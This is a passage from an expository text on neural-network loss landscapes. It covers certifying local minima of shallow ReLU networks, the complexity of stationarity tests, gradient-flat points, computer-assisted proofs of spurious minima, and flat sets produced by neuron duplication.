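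The first saddle is the point where all weights are zero. The upward group had gathered along $(0.51,0.86)$, at 1.03 radians. The errors on output 1 are $-0.6$ for $x_1$ and $-0.5$ for $x_2$, which gives $d_1=(-0.32,-0.80)$ and a contribution of $-0.85$ in that direction. At the second saddle, the downward group is still tiny and points along $(-0.65,-0.76)$, at 4.0 radians. It is active on $x_3$ and $x_4$, where the errors on output 1 are $0.4$ and $-0.8$, which gives $d_1=(-0.56,-0.08)$ and a contribution of $0.42$. At both saddles, the escape neurons have zero weights, so both points would be saddles with any number of outputs.

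The third saddle is different because no group was small any more. Wu and colleagues examined one neuron with input weights $(-0.12,0.63)$ and output weights $(0.37,-0.53)$. The errors were about $(-0.18,-0.12)$ on $x_1$ and $(0.12,0.08)$ on $x_2$, so $d_1=(0.17,0.03)$ and $d_2=(0.12,0.02)$. Turning the neuron towards $(0.98,0.19)$ gives contributions of about 0.18 and 0.12. Multiplying these by the output weights gives $0.065$ and $-0.062$, which cancel to within the precision of numbers read from a plot, so this is an escape neuron with large weights.

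The errors on the third plateau also equal those of the best rank-one fit to the targets of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which leaves a loss of 0.034 on these two examples. The neurons in the upward group shared one direction and one ratio of output weights, so they acted as a single neuron. They then turned in different directions, as the two copies do in the example above, and fitted both targets exactly.

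### Why the run ended at a local minimum

Wu and colleagues repeated the perturbation test at the end of this run, and again all 5,000 changes raised the loss. An advantage over the one-output run is that every direction is active on at least one of these four examples, so there are no dead neurons for the noise to activate.

The final point also has a short proof. All input weight vectors lie between 45 and 225 degrees, so every neuron receives a negative input from $x_4$. A small enough change in the weights keeps these inputs negative, and the network's output on $x_4$ stays at $(0,0)$. This example alone therefore contributes

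$$\tfrac12(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.34$$

to the loss at every nearby point. The other three examples cannot contribute less than zero, and at the final point they contribute exactly zero. No nearby point has a loss below 0.34, so the point is a local minimum. It is type-1, because all the $d_{ji}$ are zero when every neuron fits the examples on which it is active.

The minimum is spurious. A neuron with input weights $(0,-1)$ and output weights $(2,0.5)$ would fit $x_4$ exactly. It would also change the output on $x_3$, but a second neuron active only on $x_3$ could correct that.

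No neuron ended up active on $x_4$. When the downward group grew, its output weights had roughly the direction $(-0.42,0.70)$, so its response to $x_4$ moved the output away from the target $(0.8,0.2)$. Training therefore turned the group until it no longer responded to $x_4$. The upward group was already inactive on $x_4$.

The same data also have a type-2 minimum at the loss of the third plateau. It occurs when only one neuron is active on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all the others are active only on $x_3$. At every nearby point, the outputs on $x_1$ and $x_2$ then form a rank-one matrix, so these two examples contribute at least 0.034 to the loss. Since $x_4$ contributes another 0.34, the loss cannot fall below 0.374 near this point, and training that reached it would stay there. The directions active on $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not on $x_3$ or $x_4$ cover a quarter of the circle. With fifty neurons,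 it is very unlikely that only one would end up there, but with two or three it could easily happen.

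## Can an algorithm decide whether a given point is a local minimum?

In the last section, we used the special structure of small examples to prove that some points are local minima. A general algorithm would take any weights and training examples and decide whether the weights are a local minimum. For arbitrary functions, Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that checking local minimality is co-NP-hard, even for polynomials of degree four. Unless P = NP, the running time of any correct algorithm for this problem must therefore grow faster than any polynomial on the hardest cases. Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, proved the same hardness for functions made only of flat pieces joined at kinks, so kinks alone are enough to cause this difficulty.

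In a shallow ReLU network, example $k$ is a boundary example of neuron $i$ if $w_i\cdot x_k=0$. Let $M$ be the number of boundary examples, added up over all neurons. Each one splits the possible weight changes into two halves where the ReLU has different slopes, so together they create up to $2^M$ regions around the point. Yun and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids testing these regions one by one. It works for any number of outputs and any loss that is convex and twice differentiable in the outputs, such as squared loss or cross-entropy.

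### Testing the slopes

Let $e_{kj}$ be the slope of the loss in output $j$ on example $k$. For the squared loss, this is the error. The number

$$c_{ik}=\sum_j h_{ji}\,e_{kj}$$

then measures how fast the loss rises when neuron $i$'s result on example $k$ increases.

The algorithm first checks that the loss has zero slope in every output weight. Then it solves a convex quadratic program for each neuron that has boundary examples. It gives each boundary example a share $s_k$ between 0 and 1 and chooses the shares that make the vector

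$$\sum_{k:\,w_i\cdot x_k>0}c_{ik}\,x_k+\sum_{k:\,w_i\cdot x_k=0}s_k\,c_{ik}\,x_k$$

as short as possible. If the shortest vector is not zero, moving $w_i$ in the opposite direction lowers the loss, and the algorithm returns that direction. If it is zero for every neuron, the point is Clarke stationary, but the loss may still slope downwards somewhere.

On the second plateau of the fifty-neuron run, for example, the first sum for a grown neuron is $h\,(-0.056,-0.079)$. The neuron has only one boundary example, which contributes $s\,h\,(0.154,0.220)$, so the total is zero when the share $s$ is $0.36$.

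The best shares $s_k^*$ also simplify the slopes. When $w_i$ moves in a direction $v$, the slope of the loss is

$$\sum_{k:\,w_i\cdot x_k=0}(a_k-s_k^*)\,c_{ik}\,(x_k\cdot v),$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if $x_k\cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Yun and colleagues assume that the examples are in general position, so that no hyperplane contains unusually many of them. The boundary examples of a neuron are then linearly independent, and a suitable $v$ can give the products $x_k\cdot v$ any values we like. The slope is therefore non-negative in every direction if it is non-negative in the directions where only one of these products differs from zero. These directions are called extreme rays. Each boundary example has two of them, so the algorithm needs $2M$ checks instead of $2^M$.

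The checks depend only on the sign of $c_{ik}$. The factor $a_k-s_k^*$ never has the opposite sign to $x_k\cdot v$, so a term can be negative only if $c_{ik}$ is negative. If $c_{ik}$ is negative, the term is negative along at least one of the two rays. The grown neurons on the second plateau pass the checks because their $c$ is $0.22h$ with positive $h$.

General position often fails for real data. If one input feature takes only the values $-1$ and $1$, at least half of the examples lie on the same hyperplane. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) replaces general position with the weaker assumption that no non-zero vector is both a combination of a neuron's boundary examples with negative $c_{ik}$ and a combination of its other boundary examples. Under this assumption, an exact test of directional stationarity again needs only the signs of the $c_{ik}$ and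 one convex quadratic program per neuron.

### Testing the curvature

A point that passes these tests is directionally stationary, so only directions of zero slope can decrease the loss. An extreme ray is flat if the loss has zero slope along it. Both rays of a boundary example are flat if $c_{ik}=0$, and one of them is flat if the share $s_k^*$ is 0 or 1. If neither ray is flat, a direction can have zero slope only if it keeps the example on the neuron's kink.

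Among the remaining directions, the algorithm looks for one in which the loss curves downwards. This is also a quadratic program, but nonconvex quadratic programs like this one are NP-hard in general. If there are no flat rays, the constraints are all equations, and the algorithm can solve the problem quickly by gradient descent on the quadratic function, projecting the result back onto the allowed directions at each step. Components with negative curvature grow exponentially, those with positive curvature shrink, and those with zero curvature stay the same. For a network with $p$ weights, each step takes on the order of $p^2$ operations.

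Flat rays make this more expensive. Let $L$ be the number of boundary examples with at least one flat ray, and $K$ the number with two, both counted over all neurons. The algorithm then has to solve $2^K$ further quadratic programs, each of which has $L$ inequalities as constraints and takes on the order of

$$p^3+L^3\,2^L$$

operations. The exponential part comes from computing the eigenvalues of a separate matrix for every non-empty subset of the $L$ inequalities. For $L=20$, it amounts to about 8 billion operations, and for $L=30$ to about 30 trillion.

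The algorithm can return three verdicts:

- a descent direction, if it finds a negative slope or negative curvature;
- "local minimum", if the loss curves strictly upwards in all the zero-slope directions it tests;
- "second-order stationary point", if the curvature is zero in some of these directions and negative in none.

A second-order stationary point can be a local minimum, or a saddle from which the loss falls only at third or fourth order.

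### Rescaling does not rule out a strict verdict

The freedom to rescale each neuron's weights seems to prevent an algorithm from ever returning "local minimum", because it gives every non-zero neuron a direction of zero curvature, $(w_i,-h_i)$. Yun and colleagues prove that this direction also exists at kinks, and their shortened pseudocode, taken literally, would never return "local minimum" for a network with a non-zero neuron.

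Their full algorithm avoids the problem by adding one equation per neuron,

$$\sum_jh_{ji}\,\delta h_{ji}=w_i\cdot\delta w_i,$$

which allows only changes at right angles to the rescaling direction. This does not exclude any relevant points. Any point near the original one can be rescaled slightly so that it satisfies the equation, and rescaling does not change its loss. If the loss rises in all the allowed directions, the point is therefore a local minimum among all nearby points.

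A variant of the rank-one example from the last section can produce all three verdicts. The examples are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ with targets $(a,1)$ and $(a,-1)$, and a single neuron has $w=(1,0)$ and $h=(a,0)$ for some positive $a$. (Yun and colleagues' network also adds a constant to each output, which we leave out here.) Moving to $w=(1+\alpha,\eta)$ and $h=(a+\gamma,\varepsilon)$ changes the loss at second order by

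$$(a\alpha+\gamma)^2+(\varepsilon-\eta)^2+(a^2-1)\,\eta^2.$$

The first term is zero in the rescaling direction $\gamma=-a\alpha$, but the algorithm's equation requires $\alpha=a\gamma$, which makes the term equal to $(a^2+1)^2\gamma^2$. The result therefore depends only on $a$.

If $a=2$, the loss curves upwards in all remaining directions, and the algorithm returns "local minimum". This is a type-2 minimum, which Wu and colleagues' theorem cannot certify. If $a=\tfrac12$, the algorithm finds the descent direction $\varepsilon=\eta$. If $a=1$, the curvature along $\varepsilon=\eta$ is zero, because the loss stays at exactly 1 when the input and output weights turn through the same small angle. The algorithm then returns "second-order stationary point", although the Eckart–Young theorem shows that this point is also a local minimum.

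### One output needs no second-order test

Wide networks often have flat directions besides those due to rescaling. In the fifty-neuron run, the algorithm's equations remove 50 of the 150 directions because of rescaling and at most 50 more because of kinks. At least 50 directions remain, but at most five of them, one per training example, can curve upwards, so the algorithm could never return "local minimum" for this network. Wu and colleagues' fourth-order argument does prove that the exact point the run approaches is a local minimum, because it shows that the loss cannot fall in the flat directions either.

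Together, the two results show that the algorithm gives a complete answer for networks with one output and the squared loss. In that case the loss falls at second order from every saddle, so any point the algorithm classifies as a "second-order stationary point" is a local minimum.

We can also get that answer much faster. Once the slope tests have shown that a point is stationary, we only need to look for escape neurons, which must have an output weight of zero. If the examples are in general position, a neuron with zero output weight is an escape neuron exactly when $d_i\neq 0$ or the network has an error on at least one of the neuron's boundary examples. Checking this takes a few sums per neuron and no exponential search.

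The fifty-neuron run approaches a point where each grown neuron has one flat ray, because turning the neuron until it is active on all five examples gives a slope of zero. If thirty neurons grew, $L$ would be 30, and the second-order test would need the 30 trillion operations mentioned above, while the check for escape neurons would be almost instant.

### How many flat rays occur?

Yun and colleagues tested how many flat rays occur in practice. They trained ReLU networks with one output on data drawn from a normal distribution, using the squared loss, and ran each setting 40 times. Each run took 200,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They cut the overall step size to a fifth of its value every 20,000 steps, which brought the weights closer to the kinks. An example counted as a boundary example if it gave a neuron an input smaller than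 $10^{-5}$ in absolute value.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Examples | Average $M$ | Runs with a flat ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 9.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 36.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 74.4 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 620 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 355 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,058 | 25 |

Boundary examples were so common that testing $2^M$ regions would have been impossible. But only 44 boundary examples across the 280 runs had a flat ray, and no run had more than three such examples, so the exponential part of the computation would have been negligible.

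These results are for narrow networks with many examples. Wider networks fitted the data almost perfectly, and the errors became too small to count flat rays reliably. In the fifty-neuron run, which has many neurons and few examples, $L$ can be as large as the number of grown neurons. Yun and colleagues only estimated $M$, $K$ and $L$ and did not run the complete algorithm, so they did not report whether any point was a local minimum.

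### Max-pooling makes the problem hard

The algorithm is fast because each kink involves only one neuron's input weights, so the algorithm can check the slopes one neuron at a time. Other architectures do not have this property, and Tian and So showed in 2023 that testing directional stationarity is co-NP-hard for shallow ReLU networks with convolution and max-pooling. Convolution applies the same weights to many parts of the input, and max-pooling passes on only the largest of several values.

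Ye showed that the problem can remain hard even if the network has few weights. The proof takes the question of whether a graph with $N$ vertices contains a group of $k$ vertices that are all connected to each other, and turns it into a question about local minima. Ye builds a network with $2k$ trainable weights, two for each of the $k$ places in the group. The direction of each pair of weights selects a vertex. For every two places and every two vertices that cannot both belong to such a group, the network computes a term that is never positive and is zero if the weights select exactly those vertices for those places. The loss is the largest of these terms.

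If any two of the selected vertices are unconnected, the term for that pair is zero, and so is the loss. If every pair is connected, all the terms are negative, and so is the loss. The point where all weights are zero is therefore a local minimum exactly when the graph has no group of $k$ vertices that are all connected to each other.

Checking all regions takes time that grows roughly like the size of the network's description raised to a power proportional to the number of weights. Ye proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, assuming that no algorithm finds such groups much faster than in time $N^{ck}$ for some constant $c$. This assumption is still open. It is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers refuted in 2026.

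### Points that are only close to a kink

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm needs the exact weights, which limits its practical use. Gradient descent almost never lands exactly on a kink, and the slope need not shrink as the weights get close to it. Yun and colleagues left a robust numerical version to future work.

*Algebraic Approach to Ridge-Regularized Mean Squared Error Minimization* (2025) uses algebra to list candidate minima of very small ReLU networks with a penalty on large weights. An exact check of each candidate would take a finite number of steps, but the paper describes it as too complex to implement and instead tests 20 random perturbations at a distance of $10^{-3}$. If the loss fell along one direction and rose equally steeply along ten others, the 20 perturbations would find the descent only about 18% of the time.

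Tian and So's 2023 paper gives a method for testing inexact weights. The method chooses a small radius $\delta$ and moves each input weight vector as little as possible so that every neuron input smaller than $R\delta$ in magnitude becomes exactly zero, while the other inputs stay clearly positive or negative. Here $R$ is the length of the longest example. The method then runs the exact test at the new point. If the original weights were close enough to a stationary point that satisfies the paper's condition on the boundary examples, and $\delta$ is suitable, the new point passes up to an error proportional to $\delta$. To find a suitable $\delta$, one can start at 1 and keep halving.

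This certifies that an approximately stationary point lies nearby, but not that the nearby point is a local minimum. In the fifty-neuron run, the dead neurons have weights of about $5\times10^{-6}$. With a radius $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ or more, the method would set the input weights of most of them to zero. The new point would still be almost stationary, but it would no longer be a local minimum.

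## How can an inexact computed point prove that a true minimum lies nearby?

The theorem on escape neurons and the exact algorithm both require an exactly stationary point, but training returns weights where the gradient is only small. To use these results, we must show that an exact minimum lies close to the computed weights.

A small gradient does not prove that a minimum is nearby. The slope of $e^{-x}$ at $x=20$ is only about $-2\times10^{-9}$, but the function keeps falling and has no stationary point. Network losses have similar regions. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes paths where common training methods get stuck and appear to have found a flat local minimum.

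### Small gradients that misled researchers

Dauphin and colleagues in 2014, and Pennington and Bahri in 2017, used computers to look for stationary points of neural network losses. They reported that points with high loss had many directions of negative curvature and points with low loss had few. Many people took this as evidence that poor local minima are rare in large networks.

Gradient descent is no use for finding saddles, because it moves away from them. Pennington and Bahri minimised half the squared length of the gradient, $g=\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2$, which is zero exactly at the stationary points of $L$. Dauphin and colleagues used a version of Newton's method, which jumps to the point where the gradient would vanish if the Hessian $H$ stayed constant. Both methods can stop before reaching a stationary point. The gradient of $g$ is $H\,\nabla L$, which is also zero where $\nabla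 L$ is nonzero but points in a direction of zero curvature. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) named such places gradient-flat points in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* and showed that Newton's method also stops at them.

Their example has two variables, but the trouble comes from one of them, through the function

$$f(x)=\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x.$$

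Its slope is $x^3-6x+9$, which is zero only at $x=-3$. To the right of $x=-\sqrt2$, the slope falls to about 3.3 at $x=\sqrt2$ and then rises. A search that starts at $x=0$ or $x=2$ and reduces the slope in small steps therefore ends at $\sqrt2$, where the function is still clearly rising.

Chemists proposed minimising the gradient's length in the 1970s and again in 2000, and both times later papers pointed out this flaw. *Saddlepoints in Unsupervised Least Squares* (2021) gives the same warning for functions whose Hessian has zero eigenvalues, which include nearly all network losses.

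Frye and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a small network with two hidden layers to reproduce 10,000 images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and ran a modern form of Newton's method 100 times on its loss. After 500 iterations, 14% of the runs had a squared gradient below $10^{-10}$ and had probably found a stationary point. Another 28% had stopped in a gradient-flat region, and the rest had reached neither. One run in a gradient-flat region had a squared gradient of $2\times10^{-5}$, smaller than any that occurred during ordinary training. On a network without activation functions, whose stationary points are known from a formula, the same method brought the squared gradient below $10^{-30}$.

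The points from the failed runs showed the same relation between loss and negative curvature as the points in the 2014 and 2017 studies. Pennington and Bahri accepted points with a squared gradient below $10^{-6}$, but that cutoff fell in the middle of the values that Frye and colleagues found at points that were not stationary. The earlier studies may therefore have described gradient-flat regions, so they are weak evidence about local minima.

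### From a small gradient to a minimum

A small gradient can prove that a minimum is near if we also know the curvature. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) derives a condition that uses three numbers. Suppose that at the computed weights $\theta$ the gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$ and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $\lambda>0$. Suppose also that within some distance $\alpha$ of $\theta$ the third derivative of the loss along any straight line is at most $B$ in absolute value.

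Now move a distance $t<\alpha$ from $\theta$ in any direction $u$ of length 1. The slope can lower the loss by at most $\varepsilon t$, the curvature raises it by at least $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$, and the change in curvature along the way can take back at most $\tfrac16Bt^3$. Together,

$$L(\theta+tu)-L(\theta)\;\ge\;t\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2}t-\frac B6t^2-\varepsilon\Big).$$

The bracket is a quadratic in $t$, and it is positive between its two roots,

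$$\frac{3\lambda\pm\sqrt{9\lambda^2-24B\varepsilon}}{2B}.$$

Safran and Shamir replace 24 with 25, which gives a distance slightly larger than the smaller root:

$$r=\frac{3\lambda-\sqrt{9\lambda^2-25B\varepsilon}}{2B}.$$

If $9\lambda^2\ge25B\varepsilon$ and $r<\alpha$, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius $r$ around $\theta$ than at $\theta$. The closed ball bounded by this sphere contains a point where the loss is lowest. That point cannot be on the sphere, because the loss is lower at $\theta$. It is therefore inside the ball, as are all points close enough to it, so it is a local minimum.

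For example, let $\lambda=0.1$, $B=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$. Then $9\lambda^2=0.09$ and $25B\varepsilon=2.5\times10^{-6}$, which gives

$$r=\frac{0.3-0.29999583}{200}\approx2.1\times10^{-8}.$$

An exact minimum therefore lies within about $2\times10^{-8}$ of the computed weights. When $\varepsilon$ is this small, $r$ is close to $2\varepsilon/\lambda$, so halving the gradient roughly halves $r$. With these values of $\lambda$ and $B$, the condition holds for gradients up to $3.6\times10^{-5}$. If $\lambda$ were ten times smaller, this limit would be a hundred times smaller.

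The function $e^{-x}$ has no minimum, and it fails the condition at every $x$. Its first three derivatives all have absolute value $e^{-x}$, so the condition would require $9\ge25$.

A related method proves that there is a stationary point nearby without showing what kind it is. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) states a theorem for finding exact zeros of any smooth function with as many outputs as inputs, and the gradient of a smooth loss is such a function. Let $A$ be an approximate inverse of the Hessian. The theorem needs upper bounds on three quantities:

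- $Y$, the size of the Newton step $A\nabla L$ at the computed point;
- $Z_0$, the error of $A$ as an inverse of the Hessian there;
- $Z_2$, the change in the Hessian within a chosen distance $r^*$, multiplied by $A$.

Let $Z$ be the sum of the last two bounds. If $Z<1$ and $q=Y/(1-Z)$ is at most $r^*$, exactly one stationary point lies within $r^*$ of the computed point, and the distance between them is at most $q$. For the numbers in the last example, in one variable, $q$ is about $1.0\times10^{-8}$, half of Safran and Shamir's radius. The theorem also allows the Hessian to have negative eigenvalues, so it can certify saddles. *Computer Assisted Proof of Drift Orbits Along Normally Hyperbolic Manifolds* (2021) uses a similar test for a box instead of a ball. Both methods fail if the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

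### A computer-assisted proof for 6 to 20 neurons

Safran and Shamir used their condition to prove that spurious local minima exist in a problem where some researchers had hoped there were none. A network of $n$ ReLU neurons is trained to match the output of a target network of $k$ neurons, whose input weight vectors $v_j$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. All output weights are fixed at 1. The loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over a normal distribution of inputs instead of a finite set of examples.

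This average has an exact formula. For two weight vectors $w$ and $v$ at an angle $\varphi$, the average product of their neurons' results is

$$\frac{\|w\|\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\big),$$

and the loss is a sum of such terms. A program can therefore calculate the loss, its gradient and its Hessian without drawing any random inputs.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent with step size 0.1 until the gradient for each neuron had length at most $10^{-9}$. They set aside points with a loss below $10^{-3}$, which were probably close to a perfect solution. For the others, they had to prove bounds on $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and $B$. Ordinary computer arithmetic has no guaranteed limit on its rounding errors, so they used software that computes with any chosen number of guaranteed digits.

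Bounding the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue was the hardest part because computing eigenvalues exactly is slow. The researchers first calculated approximate eigenvalues and eigenvectors in ordinary arithmetic. They then used arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to limit how far the matrix built from these numbers could be from the true Hessian, including the error from eigenvectors that are not exactly at right angles. By Weyl's inequality, each true eigenvalue differs from its approximation by at most this bound. Subtracting the bound from the smallest approximate eigenvalue therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound $\lambda$.

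Calculating the radius $r$ requires the bound $B$, but $B$ depends on the shortest weight vector in the ball, and therefore on $r$. Safran and Shamir avoided this circularity by proving the bound for a ball with a fixed radius, one thousandth of the length of the longest weight vector. They then checked that $r$ was smaller than this radius.

They also checked that the loss is smooth throughout the ball. Averaging over all inputs removes most kinks, because the set of inputs that activate a neuron changes only gradually as the neuron turns. The loss can still fail to be smooth where a neuron's weights are all zero or two neurons coincide, so the ball must not contain such points.

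The smallest case has $n=k=6$. Five neurons nearly copy one target each, with a component of 0.99 along it and 0.31 along the sixth target. The sixth neuron points away from that target, with a component of $-0.60$. The smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.0047, and Safran and Shamir's formula gives $B\approx59$ for these weights. With these values, the condition allows any gradient up to about $1.3\times10^{-7}$, and their stopping rule guarantees a gradient below $2.5\times10^{-9}$. They proved that a local minimum lies within $1.12\times10^{-7}$ of the computed point.

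The minimum could still have zero loss, so a second lemma limits how much the loss can change inside the ball. Over a distance $r$, the loss changes by at most $r\varepsilon$ plus $r^2$ times a bound on the curvature. In the six-neuron case the curvature bound is about 29, so the loss changes by less than $10^{-12}$. The loss at the computed point is 0.025, so the nearby minimum has nonzero loss and is therefore spurious.

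Safran and Shamir used this method to prove that spurious minima exist for every $n=k$ from 6 to 20. They also found them with one extra neuron for $k=8$ and for every $k$ from 10 to 19. Each certified minimum was within $2\times10^{-6}$ of the computed point. The check took from under a minute to a few hours per point and failed for only a small fraction of points at three network sizes. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a perfect solution.

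The proof also covers nearby problems, because the loss is strictly higher on the sphere than at the centre. In the example with $\lambda=0.1$ and $B=100$, the loss at distance 0.002 is at least $6.6\times10^{-8}$ higher than at the centre. If we change the loss function by less than half that amount throughout the ball, the centre remains lower than the sphere, and there is still a minimum inside. Safran and Shamir used this to extend the result to target vectors drawn at random, because in high dimensions such vectors are almost certainly close to perpendicular and nearly equal in length.

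### Removing the flat directions first

The method needs $\lambda > 0$, which never holds in an ordinary ReLU network. Safran and Shamir's network avoids this problem because its output weights are fixed, so a neuron's input weights can't be scaled up while its output weight is scaled down to compensate. Averaging over normally distributed inputs also helps, because every neuron with non-zero weights is active on half of the inputs and therefore never dead.

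For a network with one output, we can remove the rescaling freedom by changing variables. If $h_i$ is not zero, neuron $i$ contributes

$$h_i\,\rho(w_i\cdot x)=\pm\rho(z_i\cdot x),\qquad z_i=|h_i|\,w_i,$$

where the sign is that of $h_i$. As long as no output weight changes sign, the loss depends only on the vectors $z_i$, and we can look for a minimum in these variables. Small changes in $w_i$ and $h_i$ change $z_i$ only a little, so a local minimum in the new variables is also one in the original weights. It follows that Safran and Shamir's minima remain local minima if the output weights are trained as well.

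We can also ignore any dead neuron that receives a negative input from every example, because small changes to its weights do not affect the loss.

In a wide network with few examples, this still leaves many flat directions. In the fifty-neuron run, grown neurons with the same direction act as one neuron, and only their total contribution matters. Near the final point, the network's output on the five examples is

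$$a\,(0.7-x)-b\,(x+1),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the total sizes of the two groups' contributions. If we keep both groups exactly on their kinks, the loss is a quadratic function of $a$ and $b$ with eigenvalues of about 3.7 and 7.2. Its third derivatives are zero, so a gradient of $10^{-6}$ in these two variables puts the minimum within about $5\times10^{-7}$. We can even write it down exactly, as $a=7997/78710$ and $b=3784/78710$. To get a nearby point in the original weights, we move each grown neuron onto its kink and scale each group to the right total.

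Fixing the kinks leaves out the directions in which the neurons turn, so we must check those separately. When a grown neuron turns one way, the loss rises at first order, and small errors don't change the sign of a clearly positive slope. The slope the other way is exactly zero. An approximate calculation can't prove this, so we need the formula for the least-squares fit.

When there is no such formula, we can treat the flat directions as a family of stationary points. *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* (Luo, Yin et al., 2026) uses the Morse–Bott lemma to do this. Suppose the stationary points form a smooth surface of dimension $m$ and the Hessian has exactly $m$ zero eigenvalues at each of them. Then the loss is constant along the surface, and a suitable change of variables makes it a sum of positive and negative squares in the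 remaining directions. If all the other eigenvalues are positive, every point on the surface is a local minimum.

The number of zero eigenvalues must equal the dimension of the surface of stationary points. The lemma does not apply to the saddle of $x^2-y^4$, which has one zero eigenvalue but is an isolated stationary point. A computed eigenvalue of $10^{-12}$ does not prove that the surface exists, so we need a separate reason, such as a known symmetry. For networks without activation functions, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes a reduced space that keeps only one point from each family of equivalent stationary points.

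A penalty on large weights can also remove zero eigenvalues, but it changes the loss. As Frye and colleagues note, stationary points of the altered loss may be of little use for understanding the original loss, especially in large networks, which have the greatest number of flat directions.

### Getting close enough

All these proofs start from a point with a very small gradient, and plain gradient descent can take a long time to find one. *MLPGradientFlow* (Brea, Martinelli and colleagues, 2023) describes software that finds such a point for small networks in two stages. It first follows gradient flow with differential equation solvers, which adapt their step size and follow the path more accurately than gradient descent. It then finds the stationary point at the end of the path with methods that use the Hessian or an approximation to it, such as Newton's method.

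Brea and colleagues tested this on networks that could fit their targets exactly. Double precision leaves rounding errors of about $10^{-16}$ in each output, so the lowest mean squared error they could expect was about $10^{-32}$. Newton's method and two other methods reached this level. BFGS, which estimates the Hessian from successive gradients, usually stalled at about $10^{-14}$.

Even so, almost 20% of the runs had not fully converged after 10,000 steps of a differential-equation solver and up to 300,000 steps of Newton's method. Brea and colleagues labelled a run "probably converged" if another 10,000 Newton steps did not lower its loss. Some runs that met this strict rule had losses between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-16}$, and they could not tell whether these runs were at poor local minima or still approaching a perfect solution. They concluded that a tiny gradient and a smallest eigenvalue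 near zero do not show that a run has reached a stationary point.

Their software also adds a penalty once the weights grow beyond a chosen size, so that every run has a finite point to converge to. On a loss that falls forever, like $e^{-x}$, the penalty creates a minimum that the original loss does not have. Anyone who uses this option should therefore check that the penalty is zero at the final weights.

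Newer methods can locate saddles precisely, even those that form flat families. They move uphill along the directions of most negative curvature and downhill along the rest. Luo and colleagues used this approach on a network with six hidden tanh neurons and reduced the gradient to $10^{-15}$ in about 5,000 steps. In *Hybrid Newton–BFGS High-index Saddle Dynamics for Accelerating Saddle-point Searches*, Yin, Zhang and Zhang (2026) sped up the search by using curvature in both kinds of direction. They tested it on a network with four hidden layers and 100 weights, at a saddle with 31 negative, 13 zero and 56 positive eigenvalues.

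After 2,000 steps, Yin and colleagues' best version had a gradient of about $3\times10^{-10}$, but its distance from the family of saddles was about $5\times10^{-6}$, some 17,000 times larger. Luo and colleagues explain that late in the search, the distance is roughly the gradient divided by the smallest non-zero curvature, which here must be about $6\times10^{-5}$. In both experiments, the researchers built the saddle from a smaller network beforehand and started the search close to it, so the results show how precisely these methods can converge to a saddle, but not how reliably they would find an unknown one.

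## Can one plateau contain both local minima and saddles?

The saddles in the last two experiments came from smaller networks. Neuron duplication is a simple way to build such points. It replaces one hidden neuron with several copies that have the same input weights and divide its output weight among them. This changes neither the network's function nor its loss. One stationary point of the narrow network becomes a flat set of stationary points in the wider one. Part of this set can consist of local minima and the rest of saddles, so a training run can move from one part to the other while the loss hardly changes.

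### From one point to a line

Fukumizu and Amari proved this for networks with one output. Suppose a narrow network is at a stationary point, and one of its neurons has input weights $w$ and output weight $v$. We replace this neuron with two copies that both have input weights $w$ and have output weights $\gamma v$ and $(1-\gamma)v$, where $\gamma$ can be any number. For the first copy, the derivatives of the loss are

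$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_1}=\sum_k e_k\,\sigma(w\cdot x_k),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=\gamma v\sum_k e_k\,\sigma'(w\cdot x_k)\,x_k,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function and $e_k$ is the error on example $k$. The first is the narrow network's derivative for $v$, and the second is $\gamma$ times its derivative for $w$. Both are zero. The same holds for the second copy, and the errors have not changed for the other neurons.

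Every value of $\gamma$ therefore gives a stationary point, and these points form a straight line of constant loss. At $\gamma=\tfrac12$ the copies contribute equally, and at $\gamma=0$ or $1$ one of them has output weight zero. At $\gamma=2$ their output weights are $2v$ and $-v$, so their contributions partly cancel. With $m$ copies, the shares $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ only have to add up to 1, so the flat set has $m-1$ dimensions.

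### Which part of the line consists of minima

Suppose the narrow network is at a local minimum. Moves that keep the two copies identical cannot lower the loss, because the narrow network could make them too. The new possibility is to move the copies apart. We change the first copy's input weights by $(1-\gamma)\delta$ and the second's by $-\gamma\delta$, so that their effects on the outputs cancel at first order. At second order, the loss changes by

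$$\tfrac12\,\gamma(1-\gamma)\;\delta^\top H^{\text{in}}\,\delta,\qquad H^{\text{in}}=v\sum_k e_k\,\sigma''(w\cdot x_k)\,x_kx_k^\top.$$

The matrix $H^{\text{in}}$ depends only on the narrow network. The factor $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. This is the basis of Fukumizu and Amari's criterion, which assumes that the narrow network's Hessian has only positive eigenvalues:

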